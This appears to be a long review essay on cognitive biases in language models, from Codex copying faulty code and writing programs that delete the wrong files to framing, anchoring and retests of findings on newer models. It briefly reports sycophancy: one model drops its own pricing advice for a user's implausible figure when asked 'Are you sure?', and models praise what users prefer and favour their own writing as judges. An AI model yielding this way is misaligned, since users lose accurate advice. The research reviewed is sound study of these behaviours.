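Suppose the lists are [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], so the right answer is [2, 3]. The program creates an empty collection called `found` and goes through the first list one item at a time, beginning with 5. A correct program would then check whether 5 is in the second list. Codex instead wrote the loop from the faulty function, which sets `var` to the first list and then to the second. The next line checks whether 5 is in `var`. On the first pass `var` is the first list, which contains 5, so the program adds 5 to `found`. The same happens with 3, 2 and 8. The last line sorts the collection and returns [2, 3, 5, 8], which is every item in the first list.

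Here Codex copied only one line from the faulty function, dropped the `print` line, and finished with steps that belong in a correct solution. Jones and Steinhardt saw such mixtures as a sign that Codex adjusts its answer towards a related solution. A few outputs used the borrowed loop in working programs.

The size of the effect depended on how many lines of the correct solution the prompt supplied. These are some of the results for Codex:

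| Correct lines supplied | Solved without the faulty function | Solved with it | Output contains the borrowed loop | Output copies the faulty function exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 36.8% | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 32.3% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 70.2% | 57.4% | 31.9% | 14.9% |

With no lines supplied, the faulty function did not hurt Codex's performance. With one line, the borrowed loop appeared nearly five times as often. Copying explains this jump well. Once the prompt supplies a line, it ends with the same line that came just before the faulty part, so a model that continues a repeated passage as it went the first time will write the faulty part again. Insufficient adjustment does not obviously explain the jump. The experimenters dropped 37 problems with one-line solutions, but that can't account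 for the difference. Even if none of the outputs for those 37 problems had contained the loop, it would have appeared in only about 17% of the remaining outputs with no lines supplied.

A second kind of faulty function, which joined its inputs as text and returned the result, had a similar effect. Its last line appeared in roughly 26% to 45% of Codex's outputs when the prompt supplied at least one correct line. As a control, Jones and Steinhardt gave the faulty function and the real one different names, in case Codex had treated them as two versions of the same function. The results barely changed, which rules out the shared name as the cause. Codex may still have been copying, since the lines it repeated were still in the prompt.

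### Common programs and misleading names

The other two experiments used simple arithmetic functions, with no faulty code for Codex to copy. One drew on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Jones and Steinhardt reasoned that programmers more often change each number before combining them, as in adding up squares, than combine the numbers first. If so, Codex might write the common version when asked for the rare one.

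They combined three operations on two numbers (sum, difference and product) with four operations on one number (square, cube, quadruple and square root). Codex got 50% of the 12 combinations right in the common order and 17% in the rare order. When the change of order led to an error, Codex wrote the common version 75% of the time. For example, when Codex had to square the sum of its inputs, it correctly named the function `square_sum` but squared the inputs before adding them. For 3 and 4, this gives 25 instead of 49.

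The 75% figure comes from a handful of programs, and the control weakens it. When Jones and Steinhardt replaced the instruction with a comment under the function's name, as programmers often write it, Codex did better overall, and only 27.2% of its errors were the common version. That would be three errors out of 11 if they ran each combination once in each order. None of the errors went the other way, so the bias was still in the same direction, but most of the mistakes in the control must have had another cause. The team also assumed, without counting, that one order is more common on GitHub. Still, the result fits the theory that McCoy and colleagues published a year later, in which a common output can displace a rare correct one.

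Attribute substitution is the human habit of answering a hard question by answering an easier one, such as judging whether a job candidate will earn tenure by how impressive their talk was. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex might similarly use a function's name as an easy guide to what the function should do. They asked Codex for functions whose names contradicted their descriptions, such as one called `product_plus_2` that should return the sum of its inputs. Given 3 and 4, this function should return 7, but a function that matched the name would return 14.

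Codex followed the description in only about 4% to 5% of the 90 prompts. It followed the name in 80% when the name came in the instruction, 70% when it came in a line of code below the description, and 52% when it came first. Its accuracy without a misleading name was 100%, but the experimenters had started from prompts that Codex could already solve. The drop is still far too large to be chance. Following the name may not always be wrong, though. If a prompt describes a sum but names it `product_plus_2`, either the description or the name is a mistake, and Codex had no way to ask which.

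### The same biases in GPT-3

Jones and Steinhardt also gave GPT-3 two tests that psychologists had designed for people. To test for anchoring, they used 14 questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, such as how long the Mississippi River is. They asked each question alone, and then again after a sentence stating that the true figure was greater or less than a number 20% or 50% away from the right answer.

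The percentages in the paper work out to 56 anchored answers, of which 20 moved towards the anchor, six moved away, seven stayed the same and 23 (about 41%) were gibberish. When GPT-3 changed its estimate, the new number was exactly the anchor 67% of the time, which again suggests copying. The anchor was also a real hint, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. A model that had guessed 900 miles would be right to raise its guess after being told that the river is longer than 1,000.

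The framing test was more careful. It used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with eight population sizes and 11 different fractions of people saved, and varied the order and labels of the options, for 704 prompts in all. When the certain option saved less than half the population, as in the original, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11% of the time if the outcomes were described as lives saved and 60% if they were described as deaths. People in the original study chose it 28% and 78% of the time. When the certain option saved more than half, GPT-3 mostly chose the gamble under both descriptions (84% and 94%). Jones and Steinhardt thought people might do the same, but didn't test this. GPT-3 may have been imitating here too, because the disease problem is famous.

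Current models behave differently. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released from 2025 onwards and found that anchoring still shifted their answers in the same direction as people's, but framing shifted them in the opposite direction. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found a strong framing effect in models looking for security flaws in code. Anchoring shifted the answers of six models in the expected direction and those of a GPT model in the opposite direction.

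### Deleting the wrong files

A program that deletes the wrong files does more damage than one that won't run. Jones and Steinhardt used attribute substitution to look for highly damaging errors like this. They asked Codex for a program to delete every file that imports all the packages on a list (a package is ready-made code that a program can load). They suspected that Codex would check for something simpler than the whole list.

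In one test, Codex had to write a program that deleted only the files containing all four of the packages statsmodels, plotly, seaborn and scipy. Its program correctly went through every file in the folder but deleted any that contained "import statsmodels", without checking for the other three packages, so it would delete files the user wanted to keep. Codex wrote a correct program 90% of the time when the list had one or two packages, but with three or more, its programs wrongly deleted files on at least 80% of the prompts. They deleted files that contained any of the packages, or checked only for the first one, and the second error became more common as the list grew.

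The test used only ten lists of each length, and the wording of the prompts changed where the errors began, from "both" for two packages to "all of" for three or more. Codex was also bad at long instructions in general. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reports that when the model had to chain together simple steps, such as putting text in lower case, each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. That result is enough to predict more failures on longer lists, but not what kind of failures they would be. Attribute substitution correctly predicted working programs that delete too much. However, a model that simply lost track of the end of the list would also check only the first package, and the test can't distinguish this from simplifying a hard problem.

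In a control, the prompt gave the function a name and described it in a comment. Codex still wrote many dangerous programs, though far more of its failures were harmless, such as endless lists of imports.

### Copying and imitation as explanations

The analogy with human bias worked as a way to suggest tests. Tests based on each of the four biases exposed failures, and a company about to give Codex access to its files would have wanted to know about the last of these. Jones and Steinhardt didn't compare their method with another source of ideas, such as asking experienced programmers what might go wrong, so it's hard to say how much psychology helped.

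The results are much weaker as a diagnosis of what goes on inside Codex. Copying from the prompt explains most of the framing results and much of the anchoring results, and patterns learned from GitHub could explain the rest. Neither explanation is specific to human thinking. Jones and Steinhardt partly made this point themselves, noting that training a model to produce likely text can conflict with what the user wants. On GitHub, a function's code may match its name more often than its description, and a function that does nothing may tend to follow another that does nothing. If so, some of the "errors" are good predictions. Jones and Steinhardt thought the patterns were worth recording regardless of which output is considered correct.

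Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported a similar failure without drawing on psychology. Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to unwanted imitation, since buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code.

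Later experiments separate these explanations better. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, reversed a single operator in a half-written solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus. A version of CodeGen solved 54.9% of the problems when given the correct half and 3.1% when given the altered half. The model could only add lines after the bug, which made the program hard to fix. But it solved 9.3% when given no half-written solution at all, so it would have done better to ignore the faulty code and start again.

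There is also evidence that some errors come from training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took real programs that had once contained a bug and gave seven models the code leading up to the faulty line. On average, 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the original, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. The models may have memorised the old files, or the preceding code may make anyone who continues it likely to make the same mistake.

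The most useful follow-up isolated the effect of names. Jones and Steinhardt had compared a misleading name with no requested name, but their prompts also contained a contradiction that the model had to resolve. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models working code in which they had changed only the names, either to neutral labels such as `var0` or to names from an unrelated program. The models then had to choose between a true description of the code and one that matched the borrowed names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with neutral labels, almost the same as with the original names, but only 76% of the time with borrowed names. The model could evidently manage without helpful names, so the false names misled it.

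But Shen and colleagues also found that a misleading variable name made hardly any difference when the models had to identify the variable's data type and the surrounding code settled the answer. They cite earlier research showing that misleading clues in code can fool human programmers too, so this would be a good area for testing people and models on the same programs. Their models are from 2024 or earlier. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested slightly newer ones in *CodeCrash* and found that reasoning models handled most kinds of misleading text better, though they used two to three times as many reasoning tokens to do it.

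A small study of a much stronger model suggests the problem hasn't gone away entirely. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted false names in two programs and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to clean up the code. The model corrected the names in readable code. When the code had first been scrambled to make it hard to read, the model restored the false names, even in all 12 runs of a test with explicit instructions to check them. In 15 of 17 runs that kept a false name, it also wrote a comment correctly describing what the code did. One person designed and scored the tests, so the exact rates don't mean much. But when asked to write a fresh version of the program instead, the model mostly dropped the false names, which is hard to explain if it couldn't work out what the code did.

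## Classic psychology tests given to many models

Jones and Steinhardt turned human biases into programming tasks, but many other researchers have asked models directly the same questions that psychologists ask people. One of the questions Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz used in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023) was the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second, and so did GPT-3.

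Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 12 short written problems of this kind. It answered six correctly, and they judged that all 12 of its answers resembled answers people give. They still doubted that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. Many of the problems are famous, so they, or discussions of them, may have been in GPT-3's training text, which researchers call contamination. Small changes to the problems could also cause GPT-3 to make serious mistakes, as one would expect if it had partly been repeating text it was trained on.

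Contamination can push a model's answer toward the common error or away from it. An article about the Linda problem usually gives the answer most people choose and then explains why it is wrong. Depending on which part it reproduces, a model can appear to make the typical human error or to understand probability. Neither result shows how the model would answer an unfamiliar question about probability. Psychologists have the same problem with participants who have taken a psychology course, but they can recruit people who haven't.

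Some of Binz and Schulz's other tasks had no well-known answer for GPT-3 to recall, because the outcomes depended on chance. GPT-3's behavior on these tasks only partly resembled that of people. It outperformed people in a game of choosing between slot machines but, unlike people, showed no sign of trying less familiar machines to learn about them. It did very badly on a test of causal reasoning.

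### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Another way around contamination is to write new problems. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022). A content effect occurs when the subject of an argument changes how people judge its logic. These two arguments show how it works:

- All whales are animals. Some animals live in the sea. Therefore some whales live in the sea.
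- All cows are animals. Some animals live in the sea. Therefore some cows live in the sea.

Neither conclusion follows, since the animals in the sea might all be fish. The arguments have the same form, so anyone judging only the logic should reject both. But the first conclusion is true and the second is absurd, and people accept arguments like the first far more often. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

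Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues first tested Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, and later added others. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with the facts. A similar effect appeared in the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and the cards show D, K, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 could break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Most people do much better when the rule is about something familiar, such as checking that everyone drinking beer is old enough. The models also did better with realistic rules, but the larger ones were much more accurate than people on this task and made different mistakes.

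Even on new problems, models could be imitating a general human habit. McCoy and colleagues' theory would also predict content effects, because "some whales live in the sea" is more probable text than "some cows live in the sea", whatever the premises. People may prefer believable conclusions for different reasons, such as checking an argument less carefully when they already agree with its conclusion.

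### Pairs of prompts and the bias score

Early studies often tested for each bias with one or two questions, so odd wording could decide the result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) made the testing much larger and more uniform, covering 30 biases, 200 decision-making situations and 20 models, with 30,000 tests in all. Each test is a pair of prompts in which a manager must make a decision. The control prompt describes only the situation, and the treatment prompt adds something meant to cause the bias, such as an irrelevant number. The model answers both by choosing from the same numbered options.

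This design tests only whether an irrelevant change alters the model's choice, so it needs no famous puzzle and usually no correct answer. Malberg and colleagues found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which used 30 of these pairs, scores each pair with this formula:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and each mean is the average option number over ten answers. The direction k is +1 if the treatment should push people's answers up the scale and −1 if it should push them down. The bias score s therefore runs from −1 to +1 and is positive whenever the model's answers shift in the direction people's would.

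Suppose a manager has to estimate how many of next month's deliveries will be late, using 11 options from 0% to 100%. Without an anchor, the model's average choice is option 4.2. When the prompt first asks whether the figure is above or below 80%, the average rises to 6.7. A high anchor should raise people's answers, so k is 1 and the score is 1 × (6.7 − 4.2) ÷ 10 = 0.25, meaning the anchor raised the answer by a quarter of the scale. An anchor of 10% should lower people's answers, so k is −1. If the average falls from 4.2 to 3.0, the score is −1 × (3.0 − 4.2) ÷ 10 = 0.12, which is positive because the model moved in the same direction as people. If the average rises to 5.0 instead, the score is −0.08 because the model moved in the opposite direction.

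Averaging signed scores can hide an effect, because +0.3 on one pair and −0.3 on another cancel out. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but then chance alone produces a positive average. If a model's answers typically vary by about two options on an 11-point scale and the irrelevant detail has no effect, ten answers to each prompt will still give an average magnitude of about 0.07. The scale also limits the score, because a model whose control answer already averages option 10 out of 11 can rise by only one option, so a high anchor can't produce a score above 0.1.

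Reporting the magnitude of a score without its sign can make models look much more like people than they are. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the average magnitudes for the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models were between 0.24 and 0.30, too large to be noise of this sort. But every model's average signed score was negative, because only anchoring moved answers in the human direction.

### Preferences and beliefs

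Economists usually judge how rational people are by whether their choices are consistent with one another and whether their beliefs follow the evidence. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on both standards in *Behavioral Economics of AI* and found opposite trends.

Their questions about preferences include a pair from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 work on risk. In the first, participants receive $1,000 and then choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Both questions offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second, and this inconsistency is the error, as it is in the disease problem.

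Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: an older one, a newer small one and a newer large one. Two of the families illustrate the pattern:

| Test | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference questions with a human-like, irrational answer | Claude 2: 1 of 6 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 of 6 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 of 6 |
| Belief questions with a correct answer | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 of 10 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 of 10 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 of 10 |

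The trend for beliefs is more convincing than the trend for preferences. Correct answers to the belief questions rose from two out of ten to all ten, while the two newer Claude models differ by a single question on preferences. Results also differed between model families, with Meta's Llama models giving more human-like answers to the belief questions than the GPT models did.

A forecasting task that didn't rely on well-known questions gave the same result for beliefs. The models saw 40 values of a quantity that changes over time and had to predict the next two. Each value equals a constant, plus a fixed fraction of the previous value, plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.5 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecasts for the next two are 5 and 2.5 above average. A forecaster who believes the fraction is 0.8 would predict 8 and then 6.4. People tend to make this mistake,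 expecting recent highs and lows to last too long. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made it too. The models that Bini and colleagues classed as larger (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) made forecasts that implied roughly the right fraction.

In an investment task, by contrast, the larger models behaved more like people, in that the amount they invested in a stock depended more strongly on how eye-catching its price chart was. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers to both kinds of question modestly more rational, but adding further useful information to the instruction didn't help.

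Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings partly explains the trend in preferences, though they didn't test this. The models they studied were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, because the team began work in 2023 and chose the model families available then.

### Biases stronger than people's, and biases people lack

A model may be more or less biased than people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to models of the GPT-4o generation. People tend to favour doing nothing over acting, even when acting would have better results. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, a bias the people did not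 have.

The experimenters had to word the dilemmas in two ways to separate omission bias from a habit of answering "no". Answering "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" recommends inaction, while answering "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" recommends action. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers "no" to 80% of questions worded the first way and 60% of those worded the second way. It answers "no" 70% of the time overall, 20 points above an even split. It recommends inaction in 80% and 40% of the cases respectively, or 60% overall, only 10 points above an even split. This model has both biases, but the habit of answering "no" is larger.

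This model might give someone seeking advice opposite recommendations depending on how they phrase the question. People don't do this, so a psychologist looking only for known human biases might well have missed it. Using two wordings revealed it because they also check consistency.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites Cheung's study among others to argue that models commonly exaggerate human biases. This may be true of the answers users receive but not of the process that produces them. Suppose 60% of people would choose not to act in some dilemma. A model that has learned the majority view and always gives it will recommend inaction 100% of the time. It agrees with the typical person but looks far more biased than the group, only because people's answers vary more than the model's. This still affects users, since thousands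 of them may get the same advice.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

A 2024 review of the field, *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, asked whether conclusions about current models would become obsolete within months, along with the models. Conclusions about the best-known puzzles largely did. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues had already found in 2023 that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models were mostly missing from ChatGPT. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave classic tests to recent commercial models and no longer saw the errors that earlier studies had reported, though they mention this only in passing and give no figures.

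In November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026) published a much broader retest, *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. The findings covered topics ranging from long documents to cultural bias, and only some concern human-like errors.

For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it is gone. They fitted a trend line across the models' release dates and counted a finding as expired if the line's value at the end of September 2026 was 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. On a simple comparison of rates, that finding would expire once newer models invented no more than 11%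 of their citations, a fifth of the original rate. The newest models Queen and Zou tested rarely invent any.

| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic outside base 10; inventing citations; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases; preferring longer answers when acting as a judge; failing to reverse a learned fact |
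| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Preferring one's own writing when acting as a judge; praise that follows the user's preference; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most findings that no longer hold were failures of ability, whereas those that lasted mostly concern a model's preferences or how it makes judgments. Bini and colleagues found a similar split between beliefs and preferences in much older models. One plausible reason is that developers can easily measure and reward correct answers, so they train mistakes away. Nobody penalizes a model for choosing 7 too often when a user asks for a random number, a bias that people share.

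The percentages depend on which findings Queen and Zou chose. Widely cited results tend to be striking, and striking results often shrink when someone repeats them, even on an unchanged system. That could account for part of the gap between an original effect and its retest, but not for a steady decline between models from 2024 and models from 2026. The trend lines also average over large and small models, so an expired effect may still be strong in some of them. Expired effects lasted about 16 months on average, according to a Russian news report on the study (Gubailovsky, 2026), but the time varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, but a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

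These results conflict with part of Marin-Llobet and colleagues' argument. They wrote in July 2026 that many biases grow with each generation of models, and cited a preference for AI-written text over human-written text as an example of a new bias. Queen and Zou found that a previously reported preference for AI-written abstracts had disappeared, and their trend line pointed the other way. But models acting as judges favoured their own writing more than before, which fits Marin-Llobet and colleagues' argument. Social biases had weakened but not vanished. A general claim that model biases are growing, or shrinking, is therefore likely to be wrong about many of them.

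Many published results on language models are out of date by the time they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared or evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. The median time from the release of the newest model in each publication to the publication date was 474 days, and it rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. The newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 days more.

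Gabashvili points out that an older result remains true of the model tested even after a newer model comes out. The result becomes misleading when a paper presents it as a finding about language models in general. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the retest with the same title, describes an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. All of the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends that researchers name the system they tested, date each claim, and publish later updates as additions instead of silently replacing the original.

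### A learned answer or a changed mechanism

A model that once fell for a puzzle but now solves it may have learned to reason about such problems, or learned only the answer to that one. Retesting it with the original wording can't show which.

To look for the difference, Avena and colleagues first compared how models performed on 50 ordinary probability exercises from a university textbook and on 20 problems whose correct answers are counterintuitive. Eight models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 96% on the ordinary exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the second set, with 84%. The gap between the two sets is hard to interpret because the counterintuitive problems may simply be harder.

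In their second, more informative comparison, they hid the mathematics of famous paradoxes in new stories. The models solved nearly all of the originals, apart from one on Simpson's paradox, but did over 20% worse on average on the disguised versions. The clearest test was a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the right answer is reversed. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide two goats and a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is right only one time in three.

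In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire will pay to get back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door that the contestant didn't choose and reveals the ordinary sheep. Imagine 300 such games:

- In 100, the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, and the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- In 100, the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, so the host can't reveal it. These games don't match what happened.
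- In 100, the contestant has picked the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 50.

That leaves 150 games that match, and the contestant already has the valuable sheep in 100 of them. The contestant should keep the first door. A model that recalls the famous answer and a model that does the calculation would therefore give different replies:

| Version | Recalls the famous answer | Works out the odds |
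|---|---|---|
| Original Monty Hall problem | Switch | Switch |
| Valuable sheep | Switch | Keep |

Several models told the contestant to switch, which is the wrong answer that recall predicts.

The study doesn't justify Avena and colleagues' broader conclusion that current models are not yet "genuine probabilistic reasoners." Recall seems to explain some of the answers, but a model that solves 84% of unfamiliar, deliberately misleading problems must be doing more than reciting. The new stories may also be harder to follow than the originals, and the study doesn't report how people do on them. Some of the stronger models recognised the famous problem in its new form, which makes the comparison less clean. A good mathematician would also notice the resemblance, so recognising it isn't necessarily a fault, but failing to check whether the old answer still applies is. Developers have also released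 newer models since the study appeared in June.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that human fallacies may no longer mislead models the most. The team added a wrong answer to each problem, as if the user believed it. When they used the wrong answer a person would typically give, accuracy fell by an average of 11% relative to the unaltered problems. When they supported that answer with the kind of fallacious argument people find persuasive, the drop was 7%. When they used a wrong answer and explanation written by another model, the drop was 34%.

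Some improvements can't come from memorised answers. The next value of a random series can't be memorised, so the larger models' better forecasts in Bini and colleagues' study must reflect a better way of forecasting. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the decline in invented citations, because writing a new literature review has no fixed answer. It is the greatest concern for puzzles with one famous solution, which include many of the tests that made the comparison with human error popular.

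A model can also stop making an error in its direct answers but still make it in other tasks, as GPT-4 did when it matched words to the names Julia and Ben. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others in which models spoke well of African Americans when asked about them directly. The researchers then gave the models statements with the same content in either African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race. Several widely used models were more likely to assign the speakers of African American English to low-status jobs and to convict them of crimes.

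## Disputes over what counts as an error and a fair test

A researcher who calls a model biased judges that its answer was wrong and that the test gave it a reasonable chance of getting the answer right. Psychologists studying people have argued about both judgments for decades, and researchers who study language models now have the same arguments.

### When a bias may be good judgment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many of the errors Tversky and Kahneman described are sensible behaviour that looks bad only in the laboratory. People who judge distance by how sharp an object looks go wrong in fog, but sharpness is usually a useful clue. Gigerenzer calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it works well in the surroundings where people normally use it, whether or not it obeys the laws of logic or probability.

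Gigerenzer also objects that experimenters choose too narrow a standard. They count the usual answer to the Linda problem as wrong because it breaks a rule of probability theory, but in everyday English "probable" can also mean plausible. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people break this rule. He calls the habit of seeing biases where there may be none the "bias bias".

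His view is easy to try out on anchoring in a language model. Suppose a shop owner asks a model what to charge for a lamp and mentions that she was thinking of $140. Without her figure, the model would have said $100. If its estimates are typically off by $20 and hers by $40, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error:

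(100 ÷ 20² + 140 ÷ 40²) ÷ (1 ÷ 20² + 1 ÷ 40²) = 108

The model should therefore raise its answer to $108. A bias score would count the extra $8 as anchoring, but the mistake here would be to ignore the owner.

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports an experiment with user-suggested prices of this kind. When the user asked "Are you sure?", Claude often abandoned its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its answer more cautiously. People tend to ask this question when they suspect a mistake, so it might reasonably make a model less confident. But it contains no new information about the price, so it gives the model no reason to adopt an implausible one. Gigerenzer's argument justifies the move to $108 but not a switch to an implausible price in response to this question.

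Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend human judgment on different grounds. In their resource-rational view, people's judgments should be compared with the best someone could do with limited time, memory and attention. Suppose a person's first guess, the anchor, is 64 units from the right answer. Each adjustment halves the remaining error, but is worth the effort only if it removes more than five units. The third adjustment cuts the error from 16 to 8, so it is worth making. A fourth would remove only four units, so the person should stop, still eight units too close to the anchor.

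This theory predicts that anchoring should get stronger when slow answers are penalized more heavily and weaker when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues found both effects in people in 2018, although Tversky and Kahneman's participants had shown just as much anchoring when they were paid for accuracy. The theory's obvious weakness is that almost any error looks efficient if the theorist can decide afterwards how much effort to attribute to thinking. For a language model, researchers can at least measure part of that effort by counting reasoning tokens.

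The resource-rational view might justify a pricing model that has to answer at once and starts from the owner's figure to save effort. It doesn't justify Claude's change of mind, because Claude had already worked out a recommendation and could have repeated it with hardly any effort.

### Thorstad's partial defence of language models

The philosopher David Thorstad applies this debate to language models in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper first subtitled "Cautious optimism meets anti-Panglossian meliorism". He is optimistic that many alleged biases are harmless or even desirable. But he accepts that some are real and undesirable, unlike Voltaire's character Pangloss, who believed that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

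Thorstad defends models against three charges of bias: that prior knowledge distorts their reasoning about rules, that they show availability bias when extracting drug interactions from text, and that they anchor on existing code, as Jones and Steinhardt reported. Some philosophers doubt that standards of rationality apply to software. To avoid that question, Thorstad counts something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be one in a person. An argument that some behavior is not a bias in people should therefore usually apply to models too.

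His paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, illustrates this with the Wason selection task. To check that every card with a D has a 3 on the back, people should logically turn over D and 7, but they tend to choose D and 3. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this is a good choice for someone who wants to know whether Ds and 3s go together in general. They calculated which cards would best distinguish the hypothesis that every D has a 3 from the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated.

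Suppose that 10% of cards have a D and 20% have a 3, and that both hypotheses start equally likely. The last column below shows how much each card should reduce the person's uncertainty on average, where one bit would settle the question.

| Card turned over | Letter or number to look for | Chance if the rule is true | Chance if unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
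| 3 | D | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 7 | D | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| K | 3 | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

The two most informative cards are the ones people usually pick. This result depends on Ds and 3s both being fairly rare. Oaksford and Chater think rarity is a sensible assumption about most things in everyday life.

This argument works less well as a defence of models, because the larger models in Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues' study made different mistakes from people on this task, and an argument for choosing D and 3 doesn't justify other choices. Thorstad also points out that, if reasoning is about probability, it makes sense to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is likely to be true. That seems right for everyday advice. But a lawyer who asks whether a conclusion follows from the terms of a contract is asking about logic, and a model that answers a different question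 has made an error.

The code example has a similar problem. Existing code is evidence of what a programmer wants, so some imitation is reasonable. But Jones and Steinhardt's prompts also described what the new function should do, and Codex often copied a loop that made its program fail.

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) found that language models, like people, responded differently to the disease problem when its outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. Thorstad accepts this one charge and considers the finding good evidence of a real and undesirable bias.

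Testing only questions with a definite answer is one way to avoid arguments about standards. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible departure from an answer that a computer can calculate. However, it scores judgment tasks such as anchoring by how far a model moves from its own answer to the control prompt. This detects inconsistency but doesn't show which answer is better. In the lamp example, the answer that includes the owner's figure is better.

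### Equal conditions for people and machines

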